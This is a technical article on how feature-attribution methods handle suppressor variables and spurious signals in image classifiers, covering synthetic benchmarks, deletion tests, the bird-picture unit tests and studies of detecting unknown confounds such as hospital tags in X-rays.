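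$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.5 - 0) + (1 - 0)\big] = 1.25 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0 - 0) + (1 - 1.5)\big] = -0.25$$

A bright fur pixel suggests a dog. The background then shows that the watermark is strong, which explains some of the brightness, so the estimate drops from 1.5 to 1. In general, the background pixel's score is $(y - d)/4$, so it depends on the animal as well as the watermark.

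### Changing one pixel and changing the watermark

Occlusion correctly shows that the background pixel affects the output. Setting $x_2$ to 0 and leaving the fur pixel alone raises the output from 1 to 3. But adding a watermark to a picture, or making it stronger, raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount, so the output remains $y$. The test with paired pictures would therefore find that the watermark has no effect on this model.

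Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make this point with almost the same example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Intervening on the suppressor at its source leaves the output unchanged, and they conclude that it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

A user can get the same information from the attributions by adding them up with their signs. If the baseline is the same animal under an average watermark, which is the input (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 2 to the fur pixel and −2 to the background pixel. These sum to 0, as in the paired test. But Attr% and RIW use absolute scores, so by those measures all the attribution falls on the watermark.

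### Which methods give a suppressor a score

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out formulas for many methods on a slightly more general problem ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

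$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights to length 1. Whenever the noise terms correlate, the classifier gives weight to a feature that is independent of the label.

| Suppressor gets a non-zero score | Suppressor gets zero |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Deconvolution, standard LRP | Pattern |
| Integrated Gradients | PatternNet and PatternAttribution |
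| LIME | FIRM |
| Shapley values of the output, independent or conditional | M-plots |
| Permutation importance, pixel flipping | Shapley values of $R^2$, from a single fitted model |
| Counterfactual explanations, partial dependence plots | |

(The paper's printed formula for Integrated Gradients does not follow from the method's definition. The correct score, $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$, is also non-zero unless the feature equals its baseline.)

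The left column includes nearly every method in the earlier comparisons, from both families. Pattern, in the right column, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 and 0 for the two pixels. PatternNet and PatternAttribution build the same idea into a backward pass through a neural network. An M-plot shows the average output among inputs that share one value of a feature, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. For the background pixel, that average is always 0.

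The zero for $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that a model explains, appears only if one fitted model supplies all the values. If the researcher fits a new model for each set of features, as in the original method, the suppressor gets a non-zero score. In the example with two pixels, $R^2$ is 0.5 with the fur pixel alone and 1 with both, so the background pixel's score is 0.25. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, also point out that the zero depends on using a single model to approximate the refitted ones.

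All the methods in the right column use the training data as well as the model. To see why they need the data, suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and the label is their difference. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ is again perfect, but now $x_2$ has a correlation of −0.71 with the label. For the input (3, 2), Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline still give 3 and −2. Those scores depend only on the model, the input and the baseline, so they can't distinguish a suppressor from an informative feature. But using the data is not sufficient, because the conditional Shapley value uses it and still gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

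Considering only the top features doesn't solve the problem either. Wilming and colleagues give an example with $c = -0.8$ in which the suppressor has about twice the weight of the informative feature.

### A benchmark with known signal pixels

The same group had already tested methods on larger artificial data. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated images of 8 × 8 pixels by adding three components:

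$$\mathbf{x} = \lambda_1\, y\, \mathbf{a} + \lambda_2\, \rho\, \mathbf{d} + \lambda_3\, \boldsymbol{\eta}$$

The signal pattern $\mathbf{a}$ has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left, and the label $y$ determines its sign. The distractor pattern $\mathbf{d}$ has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength $\rho$ is random. The last component is correlated noise over the whole image. Signal and distractor overlap only in the upper left, so a classifier can use the upper right corner to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left, much as the model above uses the background pixel.

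The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, $\lambda_1$ from 0 to 0.08, and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. On new images, the classifiers performed at chance without a signal and almost perfectly at 0.08. The researchers used AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, to measure how well each method's absolute scores separated the signal pixels from the rest.

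- Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1 at the strongest signal.
- SHAP, LRP and a related method, Deep Taylor Decomposition, did moderately well.
- LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, even though the classifier was almost perfect.

LIME and LRP come from different families of methods, but both gave the upper right corner, the suppressor, about as much importance as the upper left. LRP and permutation importance gave the upper right much more importance than the lower left, the only blob where the signal is free of the distractor. In a harder version without the lower left blob, the methods highlighted the suppressor even more.

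AUROC penalises methods that mark only a few pixels, so the researchers added a second measure. They set a threshold that at least 90% of the unrelated pixels fall below, and measured the share of pixels above it that belonged to the signal. This narrowed the gap for permutation importance, but the ranking of the methods was similar.

These scores measure how well a method finds pixels associated with the label, not how well it describes the classifier. The benchmark counts a pixel as important exactly when it covaries with the label, and Pattern computes a covariance, so its near-perfect score is almost guaranteed. Wilming and colleagues note that the heatmaps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for a single image closely matched their average heatmaps and barely resembled the image. A user would learn little from them about why the model misclassified a particular picture.

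### The case for requiring an association

The benchmark rests on a criterion that Wilming and colleagues propose for any attribution method:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

A feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Haufe and colleagues later call this the Statistical Association Property. This condition is necessary but does not fully define importance. A method need not mark every associated feature to satisfy it, so even a blank heatmap would.

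Their main argument is that people can misread heatmaps. Suppose a substance in the blood indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the substance's normal level differs by sex. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex was "important" may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease, or may know that it doesn't and reject a good model. Haufe and colleagues add a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex, where the weight may be removing the attribute's influence from the other features.

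The same ambiguity affects the search for confounds. Clark and colleagues point out that attributions alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned a watermark as a shortcut from one that uses it only as a suppressor. They add that the second model won't necessarily do worse on pictures without a watermark, so "correcting" it could be harmful.

### The case for reporting the suppressor

The opposing view starts from what the model computes. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the inputs of an algorithm cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. They distinguish an object's true feature from the number fed into the algorithm, because one can change the number without changing the object. Their paper is about how to fill in missing features for Shapley values, but the argument applies directly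 to suppressors. Raising the input $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1, so a score of zero would misdescribe $f$.

If a fault set the background pixel to 0 in every picture, the model's accuracy in telling dogs from cats would fall from 100% to 75%. An engineer who removed the pixel because its score was zero would cause the same drop. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) defines important features as those whose absence makes the model perform worse, and by that definition the background pixel is important.

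The criterion also excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose that two marks each appear on half of the pictures, independently of each other, and that a picture shows a dog exactly when it has one mark but not both. Neither mark alone has any association with the label, so the criterion would forbid a non-zero score for either, although together they determine the label. Martin and Haufe, one of whom helped to develop the criterion, accept that looking at one feature at a time is therefore not enough. (Their own example, the product of two variables that are 0 or 1, doesn't show this, because each variable is associated with the product.)

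They propose a causal version of the Shapley value instead. It measures what a feature adds to the prediction of the label when the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. Setting the fur pixel to 3 by hand breaks its link with the watermark, so the background no longer explains the pixel's brightness and gets a score of 0. However, the user needs to know the causal structure of the data. The formula also describes the best prediction of the label, so by itself it does not show what a particular trained model does.

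Another weakness of the criterion is that it only restricts the scores of features that are completely independent of the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely meet this condition. If a feature has even a tiny association with the label, the criterion allows any score, including one that is large only because the model uses the feature to remove noise.

### Two different questions

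Both sides are right about the two pixels, because they are answering different questions.

| Question about the background pixel or watermark | Answer | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if only the background pixel changes? | yes, by −1 per unit | occlusion |
| Does the output change if the whole watermark gets stronger? | no | paired pictures |
| Does the background pixel predict the label by itself? | no | covariance with the label |
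| Does it improve predictions made from the fur pixel? | yes, $R^2$ rises from 0.5 to 1 | fit models with and without it |

The first two questions are about reliance and the third is about informativeness. The fourth is also about the data, but it concerns the two pixels together, so testing one pixel at a time cannot answer it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reach a similar conclusion about the two kinds of Shapley value. For a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top features to their average. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the independent version than with the conditional one. This is expected for a logistic regression, because the independent version measures almost exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average. For a simulated drug response that depended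 on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional version found more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes that correlated with those in the model.

However, their distinction doesn't settle the suppressor case. The conditional version, which they call true to the data, still gives the background pixel an attribution of −0.25.

Among the criterion's proponents, Wilming and colleagues grant that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging, and Haufe and colleagues write that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer at once. The disagreement is then mostly about what "important" means and which question users have in mind. For someone looking for a confound, a high score on a watermark is a reason to check both whether the watermark is associated with the label and whether adding it changes the output. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping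 only the features a method highlights that are also associated with the label. This would remove the background pixel, but also the two marks that predict the label only in combination.

### Why deletion tests favour suppressors

Researchers often try to settle which attribution method is best with deletion tests like the one on the radar images, in which a large drop in performance supposedly shows that the method ranked the important features highest. For the two pixels, the full model has a mean squared error of 0, and always guessing the average label gives an error of 1. Deleting one pixel has these effects:

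| How the pixel is deleted | Error without $x_1$ (fur) | Error without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shuffled between pictures | 4 | 2 |
| Model retrained without it | 1 | 0.5 |

Every version of the test makes the background pixel look half as important as the fur pixel. Setting the background pixel to 0 leaves the watermark in the fur pixel, where the model can no longer subtract it. A method that gives the background pixel a high score therefore passes the test, while Pattern, which gives it zero, appears to have missed an important pixel. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for their classifier, where shuffling the suppressor also does exactly twice as much damage as removing it.

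Retraining is meant to answer the objection that altered inputs differ from the training data. It does so here, but the error still rises to 0.5 because the suppressor helps the model.

Tests that delete several features in turn give less predictable results. Once the fur pixel is deleted, the background pixel contributes only noise, so setting it to 0 as well lowers the error from 2 to 1. Whether the test rewards a method for marking a suppressor depends on whether the feature whose noise the suppressor cancels is still present.

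This kind of deletion test measures how much the model depends on its inputs, so it is a reasonable check on a method meant to describe the model. It cannot show that the highlighted features are associated with the label. Like the test with paired pictures, it may also favour methods that work by removing features.

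## Bird classifiers that can only use the planted signal

Zhou and colleagues altered a set of bird pictures so that a network could predict the labels well only by using a signal they had planted, and then checked whether the attribution methods found the signal. They call this a "unit test", a programmer's term for running a piece of code on a case with a known answer. In a deletion test, by contrast, researchers start with a trained model and try to work out which features it uses. Zhou and colleagues released the study in 2021 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2022.

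### Random labels and a planted signal

Suppose the pictures show two species of bird. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each picture and give it label 1 or label 2, whatever the species.
2. Alter each picture according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every picture with label 1 and to none with label 2.
3. Train a network on the altered pictures and the new labels.
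4. Measure its accuracy on new pictures that have gone through steps 1 and 2.

After the first step, nothing in the picture predicts its label. The second step adds a watermark that predicts the label perfectly. A network that ignores the watermark can do no better than chance, so a network with 99% accuracy must be using it.

The coin need not be fair. Let $y$ be the species and $\tilde y$ the new label, which matches the species with probability $q \ge 0.5$. Suppose a model $g$ ignores the watermark and recognises the species with accuracy $a$. Its accuracy on the new labels is

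$$P(g = \tilde y) = qa + (1-q)(1-a) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a \;\le\; q$$

The first term covers pictures where the model recognises the species and the label matches it. The second covers pictures where the model gets the species wrong and the label names the same wrong species. Even a model that always recognises the species scores only $q$. With a fair coin the bound is 50%, and if 80% of the labels still match the species, it is 80%.

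The bound also gives a minimum for the model's reliance on the watermarks. If watermarks are assigned to the test pictures by a fresh coin toss, so that they no longer match the labels, the model's accuracy is at most $q$. A model that had accuracy $p$ therefore loses at least $p - q$, which is 49 percentage points for a network with 99% accuracy and a fair coin.

This guaranteed loss is smaller when the network is half-trained or the birds themselves still predict the label. It is 10 points at 60% accuracy with a fair coin, and 19 points at 99% accuracy with $q = 0.8$, where the network may also use the bird. A low attribution on the watermark is therefore clear evidence against a method only when the network is accurate and the original features barely predict the label.

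The accuracy must also be measured on new pictures, because a large network can memorise random labels for its training pictures and get all of them right without using the watermark.

#### Why planting a feature is not enough

Zhou and colleagues object to earlier benchmarks in which a model could succeed without the planted feature. If the label still matches the species, a network can reach 100% accuracy by recognising the birds. A heatmap that marks the bird and not the watermark may then be correct, but the benchmark would count it as a failure. Clark and colleagues keep the true labels on their pictures of cats and dogs, so they have to show reliance on the planted feature by testing the trained classifiers on changed collections.

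*AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on pictures designed to have informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy, but a test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that left the centre blank would have described this network correctly, but would have been marked wrong if scored against the design of the data.

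Random labels guarantee that the network uses the planted signal, but it may use only part of it, such as a single letter of a watermark. *AttributionLab* therefore proposes designing both the network and the data by hand, so that the network's use of each feature is known exactly. However, hand-designed networks may differ from trained ones, and the paper recommends them only as a sanity check.

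### Where the attribution should fall

Zhou and colleagues judge attribution methods by Attr%, the share of total absolute attribution that falls inside a chosen region. If the region contains everything the network can use, Attr% should be close to 100%. This holds even if the network uses only one letter, because Attr% doesn't depend on where inside the region the attribution falls. But the region must not be too small.

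Suppose the watermark can appear in any of the four corners of a picture with label 1, and never appears in a picture with label 2. Let $w_1, \dots, w_4$ be 1 for a corner with a watermark and 0 for an empty one. A model that solves the task is

$$f = \max(w_1, w_2, w_3, w_4)$$

When the watermark is in the upper left corner, that corner alone determines the label. The region for a picture with no watermark must include all four corners, because a watermark in any of them would change the label.

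The same applies when each label has its own signal. If images with label 1 have a red rectangle on the left and images with label 2 have a blue one on the right, a network can recognise label 1 from the red rectangle or from the absence of the blue one. A method that marks the plain background on the right may therefore be describing the network correctly. Counting only the red rectangle would penalise that method, so the region has to cover every place where the network could detect the presence or absence of a signal.

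Larger regions are fairer to the methods but make the test easier, because if attribution is spread evenly over the image, 40% of it already falls inside a region that covers 40% of the image.

### One hundred networks and five methods

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models with ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network. They manipulated the images in five ways, including blurring part of the picture, changing its brightness and adding a watermark. They tested Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on these models. One of the four researchers, Ribeiro, had helped develop LIME.

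For SHAP, the study used GradientExplainer, which is gradient-based, although the name "SHAP" usually suggests a perturbation-based method. According to the SHAP software package's documentation, GradientExplainer computes expected gradients, a method also called GradientSHAP.

Four of the five methods are therefore gradient-based. LIME is the only perturbation-based one, so the results don't show how perturbation-based methods perform in general. A user who read that "SHAP did best" and switched to KernelSHAP would be using a method the image experiments did not test.

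SHAP put 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image, about 1.7 times what an even spread would give. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* reports that no method came close to 100%, most barely reached the level of chance, and some fell below it in some cases. (The article puts that level at 50%, but the right comparison is the region's share of the image.)

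#### How bad is 69%?

For SHAP, pixels inside the region scored on average 1.7 times the image's mean, and pixels outside scored about half the mean, a ratio of 3.3. A user might well notice the region in such a heatmap, although almost a third of the attribution lies outside it.

Small errors can produce this result because Attr% adds up absolute scores, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, 40 of them in the region. Each pixel in the region correctly gets 0.025, for a total of 1. Each of the other 60 should get 0 but gets a random error with an average size of 0.0075. These errors add up to 0.45, so Attr% drops from 100% to 1/1.45, or 69%.

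An Attr% below 100% may even be correct. The proof is about accuracy, which depends only on which label has the higher score, but attribution methods explain the score itself. Consider

$$f = 5w + 2b$$

where $w$ is 1 for a picture with a watermark and −1 for one without, and $b$ is 1 for one species and −1 for the other. The model predicts label 1 when $f$ is positive. The watermark always decides the sign, so the model is 100% accurate, and a model that ignored the watermark would be at 50%. Yet the bird still moves the score, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the watermark an Attr% of 5/7, or 71%.

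Training should discourage a model from using the bird, because the bird doesn't help to predict the label. But a network that has partly memorised its training pictures may still respond to the birds. One could check this by replacing the bird in a test picture with another bird and measuring how much the score changes.

These explanations could account for SHAP's score but not for the scores of the methods near chance. In the 100-pixel picture, random errors alone would lower Attr% to 40% only if the average error outside the region equaled the average score inside it, and the region would then no longer stand out. In the two-feature model, the bird would correctly receive 60% of the attribution only if its coefficient were 7.5. The bird would then determine every prediction, and accuracy would be 50%.

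Two methods that score at chance also have the same Attr%, so by that measure they agree about the region. But both have missed the only feature that can explain the network's accuracy. Comparing them with each other would not reveal this, because the right answer comes from how the researchers built the data.

A high Attr%, like the heatmap of the horse tag, is ambiguous because a watermark or bright rectangle stands out visually, so a method could highlight it without responding to the model. The test is therefore better at identifying methods that fail than at proving that a successful one depends on the model. Manipulations such as blurring reduce this problem because a blurred area has fewer edges than the rest of the picture.

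### Why absence is harder to show than presence

All five methods were better at finding a signal than at showing that one was missing. MIT News uses the watermark as an example and concludes that people will find it harder to trust a negative prediction.

When every picture with label 1 has the watermark and no picture with label 2 does, its absence is as informative as its presence, so the difference must come from the network or the methods, not from the data. The choice of baseline is part of the reason. In the linear model $f = s + 3w$, the missing watermark got a score of zero when the baseline also lacked it, but −1.5 when the baseline had it at half strength. LIME usually gives zero as well, because greying out an empty corner removes no watermark. SHAP, as Zhou and colleagues used it, can avoid this if some of its background pictures have the watermark. This may be one reason it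 did best, although the study did not isolate the cause.

In the linear model, Gradient responds to a missing watermark as strongly as to a visible one, but in a trained network it may not. Suppose the network has a unit that detects watermarks and outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w - 0.2)$$

so that faint marks don't trigger it. At $w = 0$ the unit's output is 0 and stays at 0 when $w$ changes slightly. No gradient passes back through it, so Gradient gives the empty corner zero. A method that starts from a watermarked baseline can still detect the effect, because along the path from there the unit is active for most of the way.

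Even a correct score for an empty corner is hard to interpret. The heatmap would highlight some leaves or a piece of sky, and the user would have to guess that the network was responding to the missing watermark. If the watermark can appear in several places, the attribution will probably also spread over all of them, so each one stands out less.

*What is Missing?* (2026) uses the term "encoded absence" for cases where a neuron responds more strongly because a concept is missing. Attributions usually explain the score of the class that a picture belongs to, but if that class depends on an absence, its pictures rarely contain the missing concept. The paper therefore computes attributions for the class on pictures of other classes, where the concept is visible, and looks for negative scores.

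Suppose a watermark raises the score for label 1 by 3 and lowers the score for label 2 by 3. With a baseline that lacks the watermark, the watermark's attribution for label 2 is −3, so the heatmap shows that it counts against label 2. The ordinary heatmap for label 1 already contains that information because the two effects are exact opposites. Negative attributions like this one are more useful with many classes, where a mark can count against one class without being the main evidence for another.

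*What is Missing?* warns that a negative score doesn't prove that the model encodes a concept's absence, since attributions can be noisy. The method also needs a picture that contains the concept. If the watermark occurs only in the training data, a user who examines new pictures will never have such a picture.

### Tracing a prediction to the training pictures

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, studied that situation. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, to separate sheep from cows, and added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often classified sheep as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which gives a user no reason to suspect a red square.

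Their method, training feature attribution, produces a heatmap of a training picture instead of the test picture. It first looks for the training pictures that matter most to the prediction. Let $L$ be the loss, and let $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradients of the loss on a training picture and on the test picture with respect to the network's weights. If one small training step lowers the loss on the training picture by $\varepsilon$, the loss on the test picture changes by about

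$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx -\varepsilon\, \frac{g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert^2}$$

The training picture helps if the two gradients point in similar directions and harms if they point in opposite ones. Bacha and George rank the training pictures by the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$S = \frac{g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}}{\lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert}$$

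They then take the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture and smooth it with SmoothGrad. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of that picture most affect its influence on the test picture.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap marked the square. The pictures alone may be enough to reveal the square, because a person can easily see that they all have it in the same corner. The heatmap would be more helpful with a subtler artefact.

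The square is invisible to Grad-CAM in Bacha and George's example, but their claim that it is invisible to any method that analyses only the test picture is too strong. GradientSHAP could give the empty corner a score if its baselines were training pictures, because some of those contain the square, although the score would not show the user what was missing.

#### How well the training heatmaps describe the network

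Bacha and George tested the heatmaps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. They paired each of 50 test pictures with 20 helpful pictures from a set held back from training. In each helpful picture they kept only the highest-scoring pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and trained the network on the result for one step. They compared this with keeping the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

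Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as more pixels were kept and was no longer statistically clear at 70%. The heatmaps therefore contain at least some information about influence.

A second experiment varied how common the artefact was. The researchers used three classes (dogs, ships and cars) and added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog training pictures. For each percentage, they trained a new network and tested it on pictures of ships with the patch added. As the patch became more common in training, the networks called more of these ships dogs, and a larger share of the top 10% of heatmap pixels fell inside the patch.

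The networks began to misclassify ships with the patch well before they failed on dogs without it. Here the data favour presence. If only dogs have the patch, it always means a dog, however rare it is. If a share $p$ of the dogs have it and the three classes are the same size, the probability that an unpatched picture shows a dog is

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{no patch}) = \frac{1-p}{3-p}$$

The probability that an image without the patch shows a dog is 33% when no dog has the patch, 20% when half of them do, and 2.4% when 95% do. Training therefore does little to make a network treat a missing patch as strong evidence against a dog until nearly every dog in the training set has the patch.

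This experiment does not test the method on a patch that is missing from the test picture, which is the case that makes the method attractive. The test pictures of ships contain the patch, so an ordinary heatmap could also show it. The evidence for the case where the patch is missing is the sheep example. The rise in the share of pixels inside the patch also comes partly from the experiment's design, because when few dogs have the patch, few training pictures have one for the heatmap to mark.

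There is a more basic reason for caution. In a linear model with a squared loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is the prediction error times the input. The errors cancel out of the cosine except for their signs, which leaves

$$S = \pm\frac{x_{\text{test}} \cdot x_{\text{train}}}{\lVert x_{\text{test}} \rVert\, \lVert x_{\text{train}} \rVert}$$

Suppose the first feature is the animal and the second is the patch, with a training picture (1, 1) and a test picture (1, 0). The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training picture then has a size of 0.35 for both features. This size is the same whether the model gives the patch a large weight or none, because the formula uses only the two inputs.

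This objection applies less directly to a deep network, because its gradients depend on what the network has learned. It is still a reason to add the kind of control that the horse study lacked. In this case, the control would be a second network trained with the patch on the same share of images in each of the three classes.

### Trying a method on a known case first

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing attribution methods against a known answer before using them on a real model. Shah, the senior author, told MIT News that calibrating people's trust in the explanations matters as much as calibrating their trust in the model.

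A hospital worried about timestamps on X-rays could follow the bird procedure with its own scans. It would shuffle the diagnoses, put a timestamp on all the scans with one of the new labels, and train the kind of network it plans to use. If the accuracy on new scans is near 100%, the network must be using the timestamp. The hospital could then run its preferred attribution method on scans with and without a timestamp and compare the Attr% with the timestamp region's share of the scan.

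A failure in this trial is a strong reason not to rely on the method for timestamps, because the real model is a harder case. In the real model, signs of disease also predict the diagnosis, so the network may use the timestamp only a little. For the same reason, a success in the trial is weaker evidence that the method would work on the real model. The hospital could make the trial more realistic by keeping some of the link between scans and diagnoses, but this would raise the bound on accuracy and reduce the guaranteed reliance on the timestamp.

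A method that detects timestamps also may not detect other artefacts. Zhou told MIT News that none of the methods seemed very reliable across all the types of signal, which is alarming because nobody knows which types a natural dataset contains. A trial run can only include artefacts that someone has thought of planting, but a network could use cues that a person might never notice. Zhou's co-author Booth gave image resolution as an example.

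## Finding a confound that the user does not know about

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies the case in which nobody has thought of the artefact in advance. In its example, an engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag that she has never heard of. The question is whether she could discover that something is wrong by making heatmaps, however many she made.

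### Networks with a verified reliance

Adebayo and colleagues used three collections of images:

- X-rays of children's hands (12,282 for training), with five stages of development as labels
- X-rays of knees (5,778 for training), with five grades of arthritis as labels
- photographs of ten breeds of dog

In the study, the training pictures of a single class, for example hands at the pre-puberty stage, contained an added artificial signal, which was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. The tag and the stripes were classed as visible, and the blur was classed as non-visible because people hardly notice it.

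The labels stayed true, so a network could still ignore the signal. (In the bird experiment, the reassigned labels ruled this out.) The researchers therefore checked each network with paired pictures. If $x^+$ is the picture $x$ with the signal added, $\hat y$ is the network's prediction and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training, then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x^+) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

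The score is the share of pictures that switch to class $j$ when the signal appears. A network counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The normal networks are the kind of control the horse study lacked.

All four attribution methods were gradient-based: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline, and Guided Backprop. Guided Backprop is related to Deconvolution, and its backward pass lets a signal through a ReLU only if the signal is positive and the unit was active. The study included no perturbation-based method.

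### The four measures

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Each measure compares two heatmaps:

| Measure | First heatmap | Second heatmap | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | relying network, picture with the signal | ideal heatmap that marks only the signal | high |
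| Cause for concern (CCM) | relying network, picture without the signal | normal network, same picture | low |
| False alarm (FAM) | normal network, picture with the signal | relying network, same picture | low |
| False alarm, ground truth (FAM-GT) | normal network, picture with the signal | ideal heatmap that marks only the signal | low |

K-SSD covers a user who knows about the signal and picks pictures that contain it. CCM covers a user who doesn't know about it and sees only pictures without it. The two false alarm measures cover the case where the network does not rely on the signal.

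For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

#### Known and unknown signals

When the signal was known, the heatmaps were at least moderately similar to the ideal one, with K-SSD scores of 0.47 to 0.76 for knees and 0.71 to 0.88 for dogs. The ideal heatmap is a rather strict standard, because a network that relies on the tag may also use the bones.

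Adebayo and colleagues conclude from CCM that the methods give no warning of unknown signals. The scores support this only for Guided Backprop. For the other three methods, similarity is weak on the paper's own scale, so the heatmaps of the network that relies on the tag did differ from the normal network's, even on pictures without a tag.

However, two normal networks that start from different random weights may also have a CCM of 0.37, so this value alone does not show that the tag changed the heatmaps. The researchers trained five networks of each kind and could have compared the normal ones with each other, but the paper does not include this comparison. The engineer has only one network in any case, so she could not compare its heatmaps with those of another.

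CCM also describes the worst case, in which the available pictures lack the signal, as in Bacha and George's sheep example. An ordinary heatmap then has nothing to mark. In other cases, a user who doesn't know about a tag may still come across pictures that have it, as happened with the horse photographs.

### False alarms

Adebayo and colleagues observe that FAM-GT is above 0.4 for every method and dataset, and infer that the methods mark the tag even when the network ignores it. The value alone is weak evidence for this, because an entirely black heatmap, which marks nothing, would score above 0.9 if the tag covered a few per cent of the picture. The ideal heatmap for such a small tag is itself almost entirely black, so the two would match everywhere except around the tag.

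Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used artificial heatmaps to confirm the problem. Perfect heatmaps had a K-SSD of 1.000, and heatmaps of pure noise had 0.965.

Subtracting FAM-GT from K-SSD is more informative. Both measures compare a heatmap of a tagged picture with the same ideal, so their difference shows how much closer the heatmap is to that ideal when the network relies on the tag.

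| K-SSD minus FAM-GT | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knees | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dogs | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

For hands, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop responded somewhat to the network's reliance on the confound. For dogs, reliance made almost no difference, and Gradient's heatmaps were closer to the ideal for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that relied on it (0.71). A user who saw one heatmap of a tagged dog could hardly tell whether the network relied on the tag. Clark and colleagues attribute such false alarms to the salience of the marked feature.

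Guided Backprop has the highest K-SSD on all three datasets, so it would rank first in a benchmark that included only networks that rely on the confound. It also has the highest FAM-GT on all three. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that methods with this kind of backward pass hardly depend on a network's higher layers, where much of the computation for choosing a class happens. If so, Guided Backprop would mark a tag whether or not the network relies on it.

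All four methods thus raised the same false alarm, and their agreement on the tag is no sign that the network relies on it.

### Why blur is harder to find

For the blurred background, K-SSD fell to 0.13–0.21 for hands, 0.13–0.31 for knees, and 0.29–0.35 for dogs. These networks had passed the same test of reliance as those trained with the tag. In all twelve combinations of method and dataset, when a network relied on the blur, its heatmap of a blurred picture was closer to a normal network's heatmap than to the ideal one. For hands, the Gradient heatmap had a similarity of 0.48 to the normal network's heatmap and 0.21 to the ideal.

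One likely reason is that blur is a property of a whole region. A tag is a compact group of pixels with sharp edges, while a blurred background has few edges and no single pixel that carries the signal, so any attribution it gets is spread thinly over a large area and looks like noise.

Even a perfect heatmap would not be enough to identify an unknown confound, because heatmaps show where the relevant pixels are but not which of their properties matters. If the heatmap marked the background, the user would still have to guess whether the network responded to the background's colour, content or sharpness.

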